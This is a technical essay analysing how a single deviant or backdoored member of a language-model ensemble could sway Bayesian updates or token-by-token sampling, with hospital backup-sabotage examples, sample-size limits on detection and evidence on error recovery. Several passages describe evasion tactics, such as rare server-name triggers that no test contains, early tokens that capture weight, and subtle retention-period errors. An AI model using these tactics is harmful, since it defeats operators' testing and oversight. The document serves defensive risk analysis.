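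Sprungk points out that Bayesian inference therefore becomes more sensitive to the prior as data become more plentiful or more precise. Ordinary evidence can also be improbable. Any particular log of twenty yes-or-no entries, each equally likely to go either way, has a probability of about one in a million. The deviant member gains an advantage only if it predicted roughly what the log would contain, and it had no basis for predicting most such logs.

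Owhadi and colleagues give an extreme example of this sensitivity, comparing two models of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 after a single precise measurement at ½. The second model differs from the first only in a tiny gap around ½, where nearly all of its hypotheses give a density about a billion times lower. The rest all put the distribution's mean close to 1. Before the measurement, both models estimate the mean at about ½. Afterwards, the first model's estimate is still ½, but the second's is close to 1. The gap, and with it the total variation distance between the models, can be as small as you like if the measurement is precise enough.

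This tampering differs from that of a single deviant member because it changes almost every hypothesis slightly instead of changing one completely. It is closer to an attack on a base model that all the members share. Owhadi and colleagues find no such extreme brittleness when the number of possible outcomes is finite. Even so, keeping w′ at 1% for the error code would require a weight w of about 0.00000002, which takes fifty million equally weighted members.

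The obvious objection to their example is that the gap sits exactly where the measurement later falls. Owhadi and colleagues reply that worst cases in this kind of analysis always depend on the data, so rejecting their example for that reason means rejecting the whole method. I think they are right about the method, but the objection still matters for an ensemble. A deviant member must fix its predictions before the evidence arrives, so it poses this threat mainly when it can predict the evidence or when someone who controls it can choose the evidence.

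### Conditioning first and averaging afterwards

An operator can avoid the takeover by changing the order of the steps. Each member conditions on E by itself and reports its own answer, and the operator averages these answers with the old weights. The result is

(1 − w) q̃(A | E) + w r(A | E),

where q̃(A | E) is the average of the honest members' conditional answers, also with their old weights. This is an ordinary arithmetic average, so the deviant member can move it by at most w. If the honest members each put the risk at 60% once they know about the error code, the two procedures compare as follows.

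| Procedure | Reported risk of lost backups |
|---|---|
| Honest members alone | 60% |
| Average first, then condition | 0.012% |
| Condition first, then average with the old weights | 59.4% |

An operator who gives 100 language models the same description of a situation and averages their replies is using the second procedure by default, because nobody checks how well each model would have predicted the description.

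The drawback of fixed weights is that they never shift toward the members that predict better. With the bag of coins, the updated weights give a 95.5% probability that the next flip will be heads. The old weights give 50.5%, and would still give 50.5% after a thousand heads in a row. This can be serious for a safety system, because the one member with the correct theory of harm may start with little weight. Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that when weights are updated on independent observations, the true theory's weight approaches 1, provided that its prior isn't zero.

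Bengio and colleagues' formula for the posterior predictive uses both procedures. The weights depend on the data D but not on the context x of the current question, because they assume that once D is known, x carries no further information about which theory is right. If the hospital's software records the error code as part of D, almost all the weight can shift to the deviant theory, whereas recording the same code in x leaves the weights unchanged. For an ensemble that may have a deviant member, the choice between recording an observation in D or in x could matter more than the number of members.

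The operator could compromise between the two by updating the weights only on evidence that no member could have arranged, such as records from an independent auditor, and putting everything else into the context. Another compromise is to limit how much any one piece of evidence counts. If the software caps r(E)/q(E) at 10, a member with a starting weight of 1% can reach at most 9.2% after one observation, but this limit also applies to a correct member with the same starting weight.

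Owhadi and colleagues found the same conflict between learning and robustness. In one of their examples, every hypothesis must give the data a probability within a factor α of a reference value, and they calculate the highest possible posterior estimate of an event's probability. With α = 1, this maximum is 0.5, the same as before seeing the data, because every hypothesis then gives the data the same probability and nothing can be learned from them. The maximum rises to 0.8 with α = 2 and to 0.99 with α = 10.

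An administrator might do best to calculate the answer both ways. If the results differ as much as 0.012% and 59.4%, a member that used to have little weight must now be determining the answer, and a person should check whether that influence is justified.

### How many samples detection takes

There is a natural reply to all of this. A member that always leaks patient records should be easy to catch, because one script in a hundred from the mixture would do it. The chance that n independent samples all miss a behaviour with probability w is (1 − w)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

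n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − w) ≈ 3/w.

With w = 0.01, 299 samples give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. An operator who can sample each member separately needs only 100 scripts, one from each member, to be certain of seeing a leak. In a test environment with no real patient records, this sampling has almost no downside, and any operator should do it.

If none of the 299 scripts leaks records, the operator can be 95% confident that the mixture's rate is below 1%. That limit is far above the honest members' rate of one in a billion, and supporting a rate that low would take about three billion clean samples.

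The calculation also assumes that the member misbehaves in situations the operator tests. Suppose it leaks records only when a request mentions a particular server, and one request in 10,000 does. The mixture then leaks on one request in a million, and the operator needs about three million ordinary requests to have a 95% chance of seeing a leak. If the operator knew the server's name, 299 requests mentioning it would be enough, but an attacker would presumably pick a name that no test contains.

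The same is true of the error code. If the operator asks the ensemble to simulate what happens after that script runs, the code will appear in about 0.5% of the simulations, so 600 simulations will probably include it at least once. Simulations of other scripts may never include it.

Jones and colleagues describe a similar gap for ordinary language models. A typical test set has hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed system can receive billions a day, so even tiny risks add up. To get more information from a small test, they estimate each query's probability of harm instead of only checking whether one sample was harmful. They then fit a trend to the ten highest estimates and extend it to larger numbers of queries. Their forecasts of the riskiest query's probability of harm in a deployment were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

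That is useful for risks that grow gradually from one query to the next. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and a planted trigger breaks this assumption if only the attacker uses it. Even if the trigger appeared in ordinary traffic, queries containing it would probably not follow a trend fitted to queries without it.

Finally, someone has to recognise the behaviour when it appears. A script that openly wipes the backups is easy to recognise, but Kalai and colleagues point out that a security flaw in a long program, or a message hidden in an ordinary-looking image, can be provably hard to detect by inspection. In those cases, 299 samples might include three bad ones that look just like the rest.

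An operator who can read every member's probabilities may still be able to detect such an output, because the deviant member can multiply a rare output's frequency only by giving it far more probability than the honest members do. Kalai and colleagues note that when an image hides an encoded credit card number, the model that produced the image gives it a much higher probability than the other models do. Such a gap doesn't prove tampering, since Fehlauer and colleagues found that honest models also disagree most about rare tokens. A lone member with the correct theory would also stand out this way.

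## Long texts sampled one token at a time

A language model generates a script one token at a time. Given the request and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end. A script of 500 tokens takes 500 draws. By the chain rule of probability, the script's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the tokens before it.

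An ensemble can therefore average at two different points. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, call the results an expectation of products and a product of expectations. A sequence-level mixture multiplies first. It takes each member's probability for the entire text and averages those:

P(text) = Σ wᵢ × [pᵢ(token 1) × pᵢ(token 2) × … × pᵢ(token T)].

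A token-level mixture averages first. It combines the members' probabilities for the next token, with the same fixed weights every time, and multiplies the averages:

P(text) = [Σ wᵢ pᵢ(token 1)] × [Σ wᵢ pᵢ(token 2)] × … × [Σ wᵢ pᵢ(token T)].

The sequence-level and token-level mixtures generally give the same text different probabilities, as *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) notes. Suppose two equally weighted models each write two indented lines. One model indents a line with a tab 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and neither model's choice for the second line depends on the first. Under the sequence-level mixture, the lines differ in indentation 18% of the time, because that is how often each model is inconsistent on its own. Under the token-level mixture, each line gets a tab with probability 50%, so the lines differ half the time. Real models mostly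 copy the indentation they see, which makes the gap smaller, but averaging even two honest models token by token can produce texts that neither would be likely to write alone.

The honest average q also depends on the design, because it mixes the honest members at the same level as the full ensemble, either sequence or token.

### One member writes the whole text

The earlier backup-wiping example used a sequence-level mixture, in which software picks one member at random and that member writes the entire answer. The bound of w therefore holds for any event that concerns the finished text, whatever its length.

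This method also needs the least computation of any way to use an ensemble, because only one model runs for each request. It works with commercial services that return only finished text, whereas explicit token-level averaging needs the token probabilities. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* adds that the models may not all fit on one graphics processor, and that spreading them over several requires a lot of communication.

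However, sampling this way doesn't make the answers any better. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected accuracy of a sequence-level mixture is exactly the weighted average of its members' accuracies, so it can never exceed that of the best member. If one model answers 80% of questions correctly and another 60%, an equal mixture answers 70% correctly. People who build ensembles usually want better answers, which gives them a reason to average at every token.

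### A new draw for every token

A token-level mixture can also run only one model per token. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, pick a member at random for each token, with probability equal to its weight, and sample the token from that member alone. Each token's overall probability is then the weighted average of the members' probabilities, so the texts have the same distribution as if every model had run every time. In a 500-token script, a deviant member with w = 0.01 is picked for five tokens on average.

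Repeating the earlier coupling at every token gives a bound for the whole text. Two copies of the system use the same draw to pick the member that generates each token, but when that draw picks the deviant member, the second copy replaces it with an honest one chosen by another draw. While the two texts are identical, an honest member picked by the shared draw adds the same token to both. If the texts differ, the copies continue separately from then on.

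The first copy's texts follow the token-level mixture and the second copy's follow the honest average. They can differ only if at least one draw picked the deviant member. The chance that T independent draws all miss it is (1 − w)ᵀ, so

TV(p, q) ≤ 1 − (1 − w)ᵀ.

The table gives this limit for several lengths, with the sequence-level limit for comparison.

| Weight w | Sequence-level, any length | Token-level, 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
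|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% | 63.2% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |

For short texts and small weights, the limit is close to w × T. Keeping it at 1% for a 500-token script would take about 50,000 equally weighted members, of which at most one could be deviant.

The floor weakens in the same way. The mixture gives each token at least 1 − w times its honest probability, so it gives a text of T tokens at least (1 − w)ᵀ times its honest probability. With w = 0.01 and T = 500, a script that the honest members would write every time might appear in only 0.7% of answers.

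A deviant member can reach these limits, probably most simply by using the end marker. Suppose the honest members always finish a 500-token script, and the deviant member ends the text whenever it gets a turn. The script then breaks off after about 100 tokens on average, and only about one script in 150 is complete. Shells commonly run a script line by line, so a truncated one might delete the old backups and stop before making new ones. The honest members cannot repair the script because the text has already ended.

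The same happens with any token that the honest members would never write. The probability that it appears somewhere in the text is zero under the honest average and 1 − (1 − w)ᵀ under the mixture. If the honest members instead write the token once in a million draws, it appears in 0.05% of their 500-token scripts but still in 99.3% of the mixture's.

Most sabotage is possible only at some tokens. If a wrong token does damage at only k places in the script, k replaces T in the formula. For example, a script might contain one number that sets how many days to keep backups. That number can be sabotaged only if the deviant member is drawn for that token, which happens 1% of the time, the same rate as under a sequence-level mixture. If there are 20 such places, such as numbers, file names and command options, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%.

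### Harm that takes several tokens

The token-level mixture can also be much safer than the sequence-level one. Suppose the harmful command consists of m particular tokens at fixed places, and no member except the deviant one would ever write any of them. The deviant member must then be drawn for all m tokens, which has probability wᵐ. With w = 0.01 and m = 5, that is one in ten billion. Under a sequence-level mixture it is one in a hundred, because a single draw selects the member that writes all five tokens.

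This assumes that an honest member never finishes a command that the deviant member has begun, which is a strong assumption about models trained to continue whatever text they receive. The calculation also depends on the places being fixed. If the command can start anywhere in a 500-token script, there are almost 500 chances to write it:

| Length of the command | At one fixed place | Starting anywhere in 500 tokens | Sequence-level mixture |
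|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 1% | 99.3% | 1% |
| 2 tokens | 0.01% | about 5% | 1% |
| 3 tokens | 0.0001% | about 0.05% | 1% |
| 5 tokens | one in ten billion | about one in 20 million | 1% |

At this length, the token-level mixture makes a harmful command more likely if it is one or two consecutive tokens long, and less likely if it is three or more. In longer texts, a command must be longer before it becomes less likely. In a text of a million tokens, even a three-token command would have about a 63% chance of appearing somewhere.

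The tokens may not have to be consecutive either. Suppose five small changes would together disable the backups, and the deviant member can make the next change at any turn it gets. It then needs only five of the 500 draws, and it gets at least that many 56% of the time. The factor wᵐ protects only when the harm needs a run of tokens that honest members would interrupt, such as a long password or the address of an outside server.

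An operator might compromise by picking a new member every 50 tokens. A 500-token script then takes ten draws, so the chance that the deviant member writes any of it is 9.6%, far below the 99.3% when a member is drawn for every token. But if the deviant member is drawn, it writes 50 tokens in a row, enough for most harmful commands. For a five-token command that fits inside one block and can appear in any of them, the 9.6% risk is higher than under either of the original designs. Blocks protect against harm that has to span several of them, such as a flaw that requires matching changes at the beginning and end of a program.

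### Averaging tokens with updated weights

A third design averages at every token but changes the weights as the text grows. Before each token, it uses Bayes' rule to update each member's weight based on the tokens written so far.

This produces exactly the sequence-level mixture. To prove it, write Pᵢ(t) for the probability that member i gives to the first t tokens of a text, and M(t) for the weighted average Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(t). The sequence-level mixture's probability for token t, given the tokens before it, is the ratio M(t)/M(t − 1), which Malinin and Gales also give. By the chain rule, Pᵢ(t) is Pᵢ(t − 1) times member i's probability for token t. Substituting this into the ratio gives

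M(t)/M(t − 1) = Σ vᵢ pᵢ(token t), where vᵢ = wᵢ Pᵢ(t − 1)/M(t − 1).

The vᵢ are the updated weights, so each step of the third design uses the sequence-level mixture's own next-token probabilities. Multiplying the steps together gives

M(1)/M(0) × M(2)/M(1) × … × M(T)/M(T − 1) = M(T),

because every M in between cancels and M(0) is 1. M(T) is the sequence-level mixture's probability for the whole text, so the bound of w holds for whole texts of any length.

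We can also imagine that one unknown member is writing the whole text. The deviant member's updated weight is then the probability, given the text so far, that it is the writer.

Suppose the deviant member opens every script with an unusual one-token comment, which the honest average gives a probability of one in 10,000. With w = 0.01, the comment appears in 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1.01%, of scripts. When it does, the deviant member's weight jumps from 1% to 99%, and it effectively controls the rest of the script. In all other scripts, its weight drops to zero, because it gave no probability to any other opening. Its average weight over all scripts is still 1.01% × 99%, or 1%. This average stays the same at every later token and for any deviant strategy, even if the member's weight is concentrated in a few texts.

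Fixed and updated weights therefore protect different things. These are the figures for a deviant member with w = 0.01 and a 500-token script:

| | Fixed weights | Updated weights, or one member writes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to one next-token probability | 1 percentage point | almost 100 percentage points |
| Largest change to the probability of an event about the whole script | 99.3 percentage points | 1 percentage point |

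The relevant guarantee comes from fixed weights if the hospital acts on the ensemble's prediction of the next line of a server log, and from updated weights if it runs whole scripts that the ensemble has written. Sampling a script doesn't require computing the updated weights, because picking one member at the start and letting it write the whole script gives the same distribution. Only that one model has to run.

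Under the proof, only tokens the ensemble drew should change the weights, which excludes the user's messages. If the software also updated on those messages, an attacker could type the unusual comment and give the deviant member 99% of the weight before the answer began. If the software resets the weights after each answer, every answer is a new draw, and the chance that the deviant member writes at least one answer in a conversation of 20 is again 18%. Carrying the weights over keeps the limit at 1% for the whole conversation, but in the conversations that are affected, the deviant member writes every answer.

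### Translation and speech recognition

Malinin and Gales compared the two kinds of averaging in 2020. They trained ten translation models for each of two language pairs, and six speech recognition models. Within each group, the models differed only in their random seeds. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation (higher is better), and speech recognition by the percentage of words the model got wrong.

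| Test | Single model | Sequence-level | Token-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, news (BLEU) | 28.8 | 29.9 | 30.1 |
| English to French, news (BLEU) | 45.4 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| English to German, medical (BLEU) | 29.9 | 31.4 | 32.1 |
| English to French, medical (BLEU) | 51.3 | 52.8 | 52.7 |
| Clear recordings of books (word errors) | 5.6% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Harder recordings of books (word errors) | 14.7% | 12.6% | 11.3% |
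| Recordings of meetings (word errors) | 78.7% | 53.4% | 50.4% |

Token-level averaging did better on everything except medical translation into French. The choice between the two kinds of averaging mattered less than using an ensemble at all, especially for translation.

The sequence-level ensembles beat the single models here. This is consistent with the result of Chan and colleagues, which is about sampling, because Malinin and Gales used beam search. Beam search keeps a handful of the most probable partial texts, extends them and outputs the best one. It favours texts to which several members give a high probability, so it can correct an individual member's mistakes. But the bound of w doesn't protect its output, because a small change in probability can decide which text ranks first.

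Malinin and Gales suspect that token-level averaging won because beam search also chooses one token at a time. That may not be the whole explanation, because they also measured how well each ensemble predicted the correct transcript without any search. On the harder recordings of books, the loss per token was 0.48 for the token-level ensemble and 0.58 for the sequence-level ensemble, which correspond to typical probabilities of 62% and 56% for each correct token. This difference may be partly because a sequence-level ensemble gives more weight to members that predicted the earlier tokens better. If one member gives each token 20% more probability than another, its relative weight grows about 95-fold over 25 tokens. By the end of a sentence, a sequence-level ensemble's predictions may depend mostly on one or two members, while a token-level ensemble still averages all six.

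They also found that four to six translation models, or two or three speech models, gave most of the improvement. An operator who cares only about accuracy would probably stop there, which leaves each member with a large weight. In an ensemble of five, w is 0.2. If the operator sampled a 25-token sentence from the token-level mixture, a deviant member would write at least one token 99.6% of the time.

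None of these models was hostile, so the small advantage of token-level averaging is not evidence of how well it would resist a hostile one.

### Current practice with language models

Token-level averaging is still the usual choice. Fairseq, the software Malinin and Gales used, combined models this way, and both Fu and colleagues and Chan and colleagues call it the common approach for language models. An operator who installs a standard ensembling tool will therefore probably get token-level averaging, whose limit grows with the length of the text.

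Fu and colleagues mainly wanted to make this design faster. Running every model for every token is slow, and putting the models on separate processors didn't help much because they had to communicate after each token. When one randomly chosen model generates each token, it must first process the tokens the others have generated since it was last chosen. It can do this in a single pass, which takes little longer than generating one token. For two small Qwen models, this raised the speed from 33 to 58 tokens per second, close to the 64 of a single model. Across the combinations they tested, the method was 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as running the models one after another.

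Random selection was about as accurate as full averaging, as expected from the mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two Qwen models scored 79.8% and 79.4% separately, while full averaging scored 83.1% and random selection 83.0%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the same models scored 66.8% and 39.5% separately. Full averaging scored 66.1% and random selection 65.6%, both slightly below the better model.

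These gains may be somewhat overstated. Fu and colleagues reported results for the best weights they found in a search in steps of 0.1. Their ensembles also used only each model's five or ten most probable tokens, which removes many unlikely tokens and could improve accuracy by itself. Still, the GSM8K result suggests why people accept the weaker security of token-level averaging, since sampling from a sequence-level mixture could not have scored above 79.8%.

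Random selection has a practical advantage over full averaging because each token comes from a single model, and the software can record which one. If a script wipes the backups, investigators can use the record to check which model wrote the command. This makes a model that repeatedly attempts sabotage much easier to find, though it doesn't lower the chance of sabotage.

The method works only if the software samples each token. If it always takes the most probable token, as in the earlier threshold decisions, it has to run every model to find that token, and the coupling proof no longer applies.

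Fu and colleagues also point out that random selection is the simplest form of routing. A trained router instead chooses a model for each token based on the text so far, which can improve accuracy further but means the weights are no longer fixed. If w_t is the largest chance, over all possible earlier texts, of picking the deviant member at token t, the coupling gives a bound of 1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)…(1 − w_T). A router that always sends shell commands to one specialist gives that specialist a weight of 1 on the tokens where it could do the most damage.

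### Sampling from other sequence-level ensembles

Chan and colleagues take the opposite approach and try to combine models over whole texts. This is easy for an average, since it is enough to pick one member at random and sample the whole text from it. It is harder for other rules, such as a product of the members' probabilities, which has to be rescaled so that the probabilities of all possible texts add up to one. That sum can't be computed term by term because there are infinitely many possible texts.

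They illustrate the problem with GPT-2, a small, old language model, and two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the two sets of probabilities should favour people who are both physicists and authors. Multiplying and rescaling at every token gave too much probability to bland endings such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", because bland words are fairly likely at each step under both prompts even if the complete sentence isn't. They then compared the results with the probability of each ending after the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 when they multiplied the probabilities of whole texts and 0.090 when they multiplied token by token.

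Their solution is sequential Monte Carlo, a method that builds many candidate texts at once:

1. Start several empty texts, called particles. Most of the experiments used ten.
2. Extend each particle by one token, drawn from an approximate distribution that is easy to sample.
3. Multiply the particle's weight by a correction, which compares how much the token changes the ensemble's score for the text with how likely the approximate distribution was to choose it.
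4. If a few particles have come to hold most of the weight, draw a new set in proportion to weight, which copies the strong ones and drops the weak ones.
5. Repeat until every particle is complete, then choose one at random by weight.

With enough particles, the output follows the intended distribution over whole texts. If the models divide text into tokens differently, the method works with bytes instead.

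The team tested it on five tasks with models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, mostly by combining two prompts for the same model. When Llama had to sort words alphabetically, the two prompts were right 37.1% and 35.9% of the time. Averaging their probabilities scored 37.5%, multiplying them scored 41.2%, and taking the smaller of the two scored 43.2%. Multiplying and taking the smaller also beat averaging on most other combinations, although on MMLU no rule beat the better prompt alone. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and each test used 100 questions, so the results may not carry over to the largest current models.

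Ten particles can also be too few. On GSM8K, Phi's two prompts scored 15.4% and 5.3%, so an exact average would score about 10%, but the measured score was 3.9%. A similar error could go unnoticed under rules for which the exact score isn't known.

The method is also slow. For one task that asked for structured data, Llama took 0.33 seconds on its own, 1.9 seconds with token-by-token combination, and 4.6 seconds with ten particles. Combining different models byte by byte took between 76 and 155 seconds.

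Without further safeguards, the best-scoring rules are the wrong choice for an operator worried about a deviant member. The product gives every member a veto because it is a geometric pool, and the minimum also gives every member a veto. As described earlier, a deviant member can use its veto to force its own script through, and better sampling only reproduces that result more faithfully.

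## What the other members do after a deviant token

The limit 1 − (1 − w)ᵀ is the chance that a deviant member writes at least one token of a text, but the damage also depends on what the honest members write next. This dependence matters mainly in token-level mixtures with fixed weights, because in a sequence-level mixture the deviant member writes either the whole text or none of it.

Suppose the hospital's script is meant to copy last night's backups to a second server. The deviant member is drawn at the start of a line and writes a delete command where the others would have written a copy command. The honest members may end that line harmlessly and write the copy command on the next one. Or, because file names usually follow a delete command, they may add the names of the backup files and so write all of the sabotage except its first token.

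The earlier figure of one in ten billion for a five-token harmful command at a fixed place assumed that honest members never continue such a command. Suppose instead that they never start it, but that once it has begun, each honest member writes the next harmful token with probability g. The whole command then has probability

w × [w + (1 − w)g]⁴.

| g | Chance of the complete command, w = 0.01 |
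|---|---|
| 0 | one in ten billion |
| 0.1 | about one in 700,000 |
| 0.5 | about one in 1,500 |
| 0.9 | about one in 150 |
| 1 | one in 100 |

At g = 1, the token-level mixture no longer has any advantage over the sequence-level one for this command. If the command can also start anywhere in a 500-token script, it has roughly a 96% chance of appearing at g = 0.9.

### A text that goes off track and comes back

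A simple two-state model shows how much recovery matters. A text is on track if it is going where the honest members would have taken it, and off track otherwise. At each token, an on-track text goes off track with probability w, and an off-track text returns with probability c. The results below are for w = 0.01 and a 500-token text that starts on track.

| Recovery probability c | Average length of a detour | Expected tokens off track | Chance that the text ends off track |
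|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never ends | 402 | 99.3% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 tokens | 373 | 90.5% |
| 0.01 | 100 tokens | 226 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10 tokens | 45 | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 2 tokens | 10 | 2.0% |

The deviant member writes about five tokens in every row. When c is much larger than w, the chance of ending off track is close to w/c and stops growing with the length of the text.

Recovery shortens the detours but doesn't prevent them. Whether that is enough depends on how the hospital uses the text. If the ensemble reasons at length and the administrator reads only the conclusion, the last column is the relevant one. If the ensemble writes a script and a server runs every line, a delete command does damage even if the rest of the script is correct.

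An AI agent that acts as it goes is in between, because it may have time to correct a mistake before the mistake causes a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models this with a third state, permanent failure. Its illustrative values are a 3% chance of a new error at each step and a 5% chance that an existing error becomes a failure. If an error can either be corrected or become a failure in a given step, but not both, an agent that never recovers fails after about 53 steps on average. With a 45% chance of recovering from an error at each step, it lasts about 353 steps on average.

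### Evidence that models continue from an error

The experiments described here all tested single models, not mixtures with a deviant member. They are still informative about c and g, because an honest member has to continue text containing a token it would not have chosen.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The models had to say whether a number was prime, whether a US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models nearly always answered "yes" or "no" before giving any reasoning. They were often wrong, and they then always justified the wrong answer. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9677 is prime and claimed that it equals 13 × 745.

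When shown their own false claims separately in a new session, ChatGPT rejected 67% and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The models could therefore have avoided most of these claims, and apparently made them because they were consistent with the first word of the answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the number of wrong answers, but GPT-4 still made false claims of this kind in about 95% of the wrong answers that remained.

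These are old models, and the questions were chosen to be too hard to answer in one token. The experiment also started from the models' own errors. Honest members might abandon a deviant member's "no" more easily if they would have confidently answered "yes".

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, came closer to measuring the effect of one token. They took an answer from GPT-3.5 and, at each position, swapped in every alternative token that the model had given a probability of at least 5%, up to ten. They had the model complete each altered text 30 times and checked whether the final answers changed. One question involved an American actress born on a certain date. When the model's reasoning named "Robin" at a particular point, the completions usually gave the correct answer, Robin Tunney, but when it named "Mia", nearly all of them gave the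 wrong actress, Mia Sara. In a mathematics problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket for an unnecessary remark.

The team analysed about 30 questions for each of seven tasks and looked for abrupt shifts in the likely outcome as the answer progressed. They found at least one shift in 63% of answers for joining the last letters of several names, 27% to 43% for mathematics and general knowledge, 7% for short stories and none for a coin-flipping puzzle. In most of the answers without a shift, the model gave one outcome a high probability throughout. So c probably varies a lot from token to token. A deviant member could also write tokens far below the 5% cutoff, and the experiment gives no information about those.

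The effect of a deviant token also depends on its position. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the opening tokens of a response strongly influence the rest, and that training can reduce this dependence. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also reports a training method whose effect lasts well beyond the opening. For models that reason before they answer, *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that the first step had a disproportionate influence on the conclusion in the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families. A deviant member with w = 0.01 has only about a 10% chance of writing any of the first ten tokens, so most of the tokens it writes come later, when they may matter less.

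For agents, *ReCAPA* (2026) defines a measure of persistence called the error propagation rate. It is the probability of an error k steps after an earlier error, minus the probability of an error k steps after a correct step. In the two-state example this rate equals (1 − w − c)ᵏ, so an operator who measures it can work out c. For example, if w is 0.01, a rate of 0.4 after three steps means that c is about 0.25.

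*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of repeated runs in which one departure from the usual sequence of tool calls raised by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next call would also depart. If a two-state model of usual and unusual calls held, the increase would shrink to about 5 points one call later. That would be fairly quick recovery, although an unusual call isn't necessarily a wrong one. The paper also mentions a test in which every model had some runs that derailed, so an average like this can hide a few runs that never recover.

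### Evidence that models recover

The closest experimental parallel to a deviant token is an error that someone else inserts into a model's reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested this on models with 7 to 671 billion parameters. Every model corrected itself at least sometimes, including those not advertised as able to. Some marked the correction with a phrase such as "wait a minute", and others simply continued with the right value. However, the inserted errors meaningfully reduced the accuracy of every model except DeepSeek's R1.

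*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also inserted errors into models' reasoning, and found that the models often gave the correct final answer even though the reasoning stayed corrupted. A correct final answer is enough for an administrator who reads only the conclusion, but it doesn't protect a hospital that runs the intermediate text as commands.

Some models reason in internal states instead of written words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found that such a model settled on one answer and then changed to another in 32% of cases. Accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest, but only 52% of the changes led to the correct answer. Nobody had inserted an error, so the result shows that a model can change its answer but not that it can resist another member's tokens.

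A model that recovers from one kind of error may not recover from another. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), training on artificial mistakes failed to teach models to correct their own, even when the artificial mistakes covered the plausible ones. Recovery may be even less likely with a deviant member, which can choose errors that are hard to notice. For example, a script that keeps backups for 3 days instead of 30 contains nothing that looks wrong, unlike an arithmetic slip, which often leads to a contradiction a few lines later.

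A mixture may recover more easily than most of its members. Suppose that 94 of the 99 honest models would continue from a deviant token and the other five would start a correction whenever they were drawn. Each token then has a 5% chance of starting a correction, so one starts after 20 tokens on average. The other models may well continue the correction for the same reason that they continued the error. But this doesn't help if all the honest models overlook the same errors, and studies of shared mistakes suggest that many will. The deviant member can also interfere, since it has an 18% chance of being drawn at least once during a 20-token correction.

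An operator can estimate c with the method of Bigelow and colleagues, which also works on an ensemble. The operator inserts a token into an honest text, lets the honest members continue, and counts how often they reach the original outcome. The method used about a million tokens for each answer, which cost about $2 with GPT-3.5, and testing only a few positions would cost much less. The inserted tokens should be ones that an attacker would choose, because random ones would probably make recovery look too easy.

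### Do errors grow exponentially with length?

There is an older dispute about the same question for single models. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that models which write one token at a time are bound to fail on long texts. If each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token independently has an error probability of e = 1%, the probability of an error-free answer is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence between tokens was a strong assumption. But he repeated the argument at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

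Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, notes that the formula assumes e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. He proposes testing the formula against a two-state model with recovery, particularly for systems in which a checker rejects wrong steps and the model retries.

LeCun's formula is the compounding formula with e in place of w. For a token-level mixture, though, independence is guaranteed rather than assumed, because the software makes a separate draw for each token. The only dispute is how many of the deviant member's tokens do lasting damage.

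Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply to LeCun that most tokens hardly matter. They divide a text into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connections, and n − k others, and propose that

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where e_non falls towards zero as the context grows. Their estimate that 5% to 10% of tokens are key comes from studies of how much each token depends on distant context. If 90 of 1,000 tokens are key, with an error rate of 1%, and the others are never wrong, the whole text is correct 40% of the time instead of 0.004%.

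That is a large improvement, but if 9% of tokens are key at every length, k grows in proportion to n, and the chance of a correct text still falls exponentially, only more slowly. To avoid this, k has to grow more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues consider growth like log n, growth like √n, and a k that stops growing, in which case reliability no longer depends on length. They offer slow growth as a hypothesis and say that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark. A long argument about a few facts might well have a nearly fixed number of key decisions, but a script that handles twice as many servers probably has about twice as many.

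They also expect that after a key token goes wrong, later tokens will agree with the mistake, producing a fluent but wrong continuation. They would therefore expect c to be high after most tokens and low after a few.

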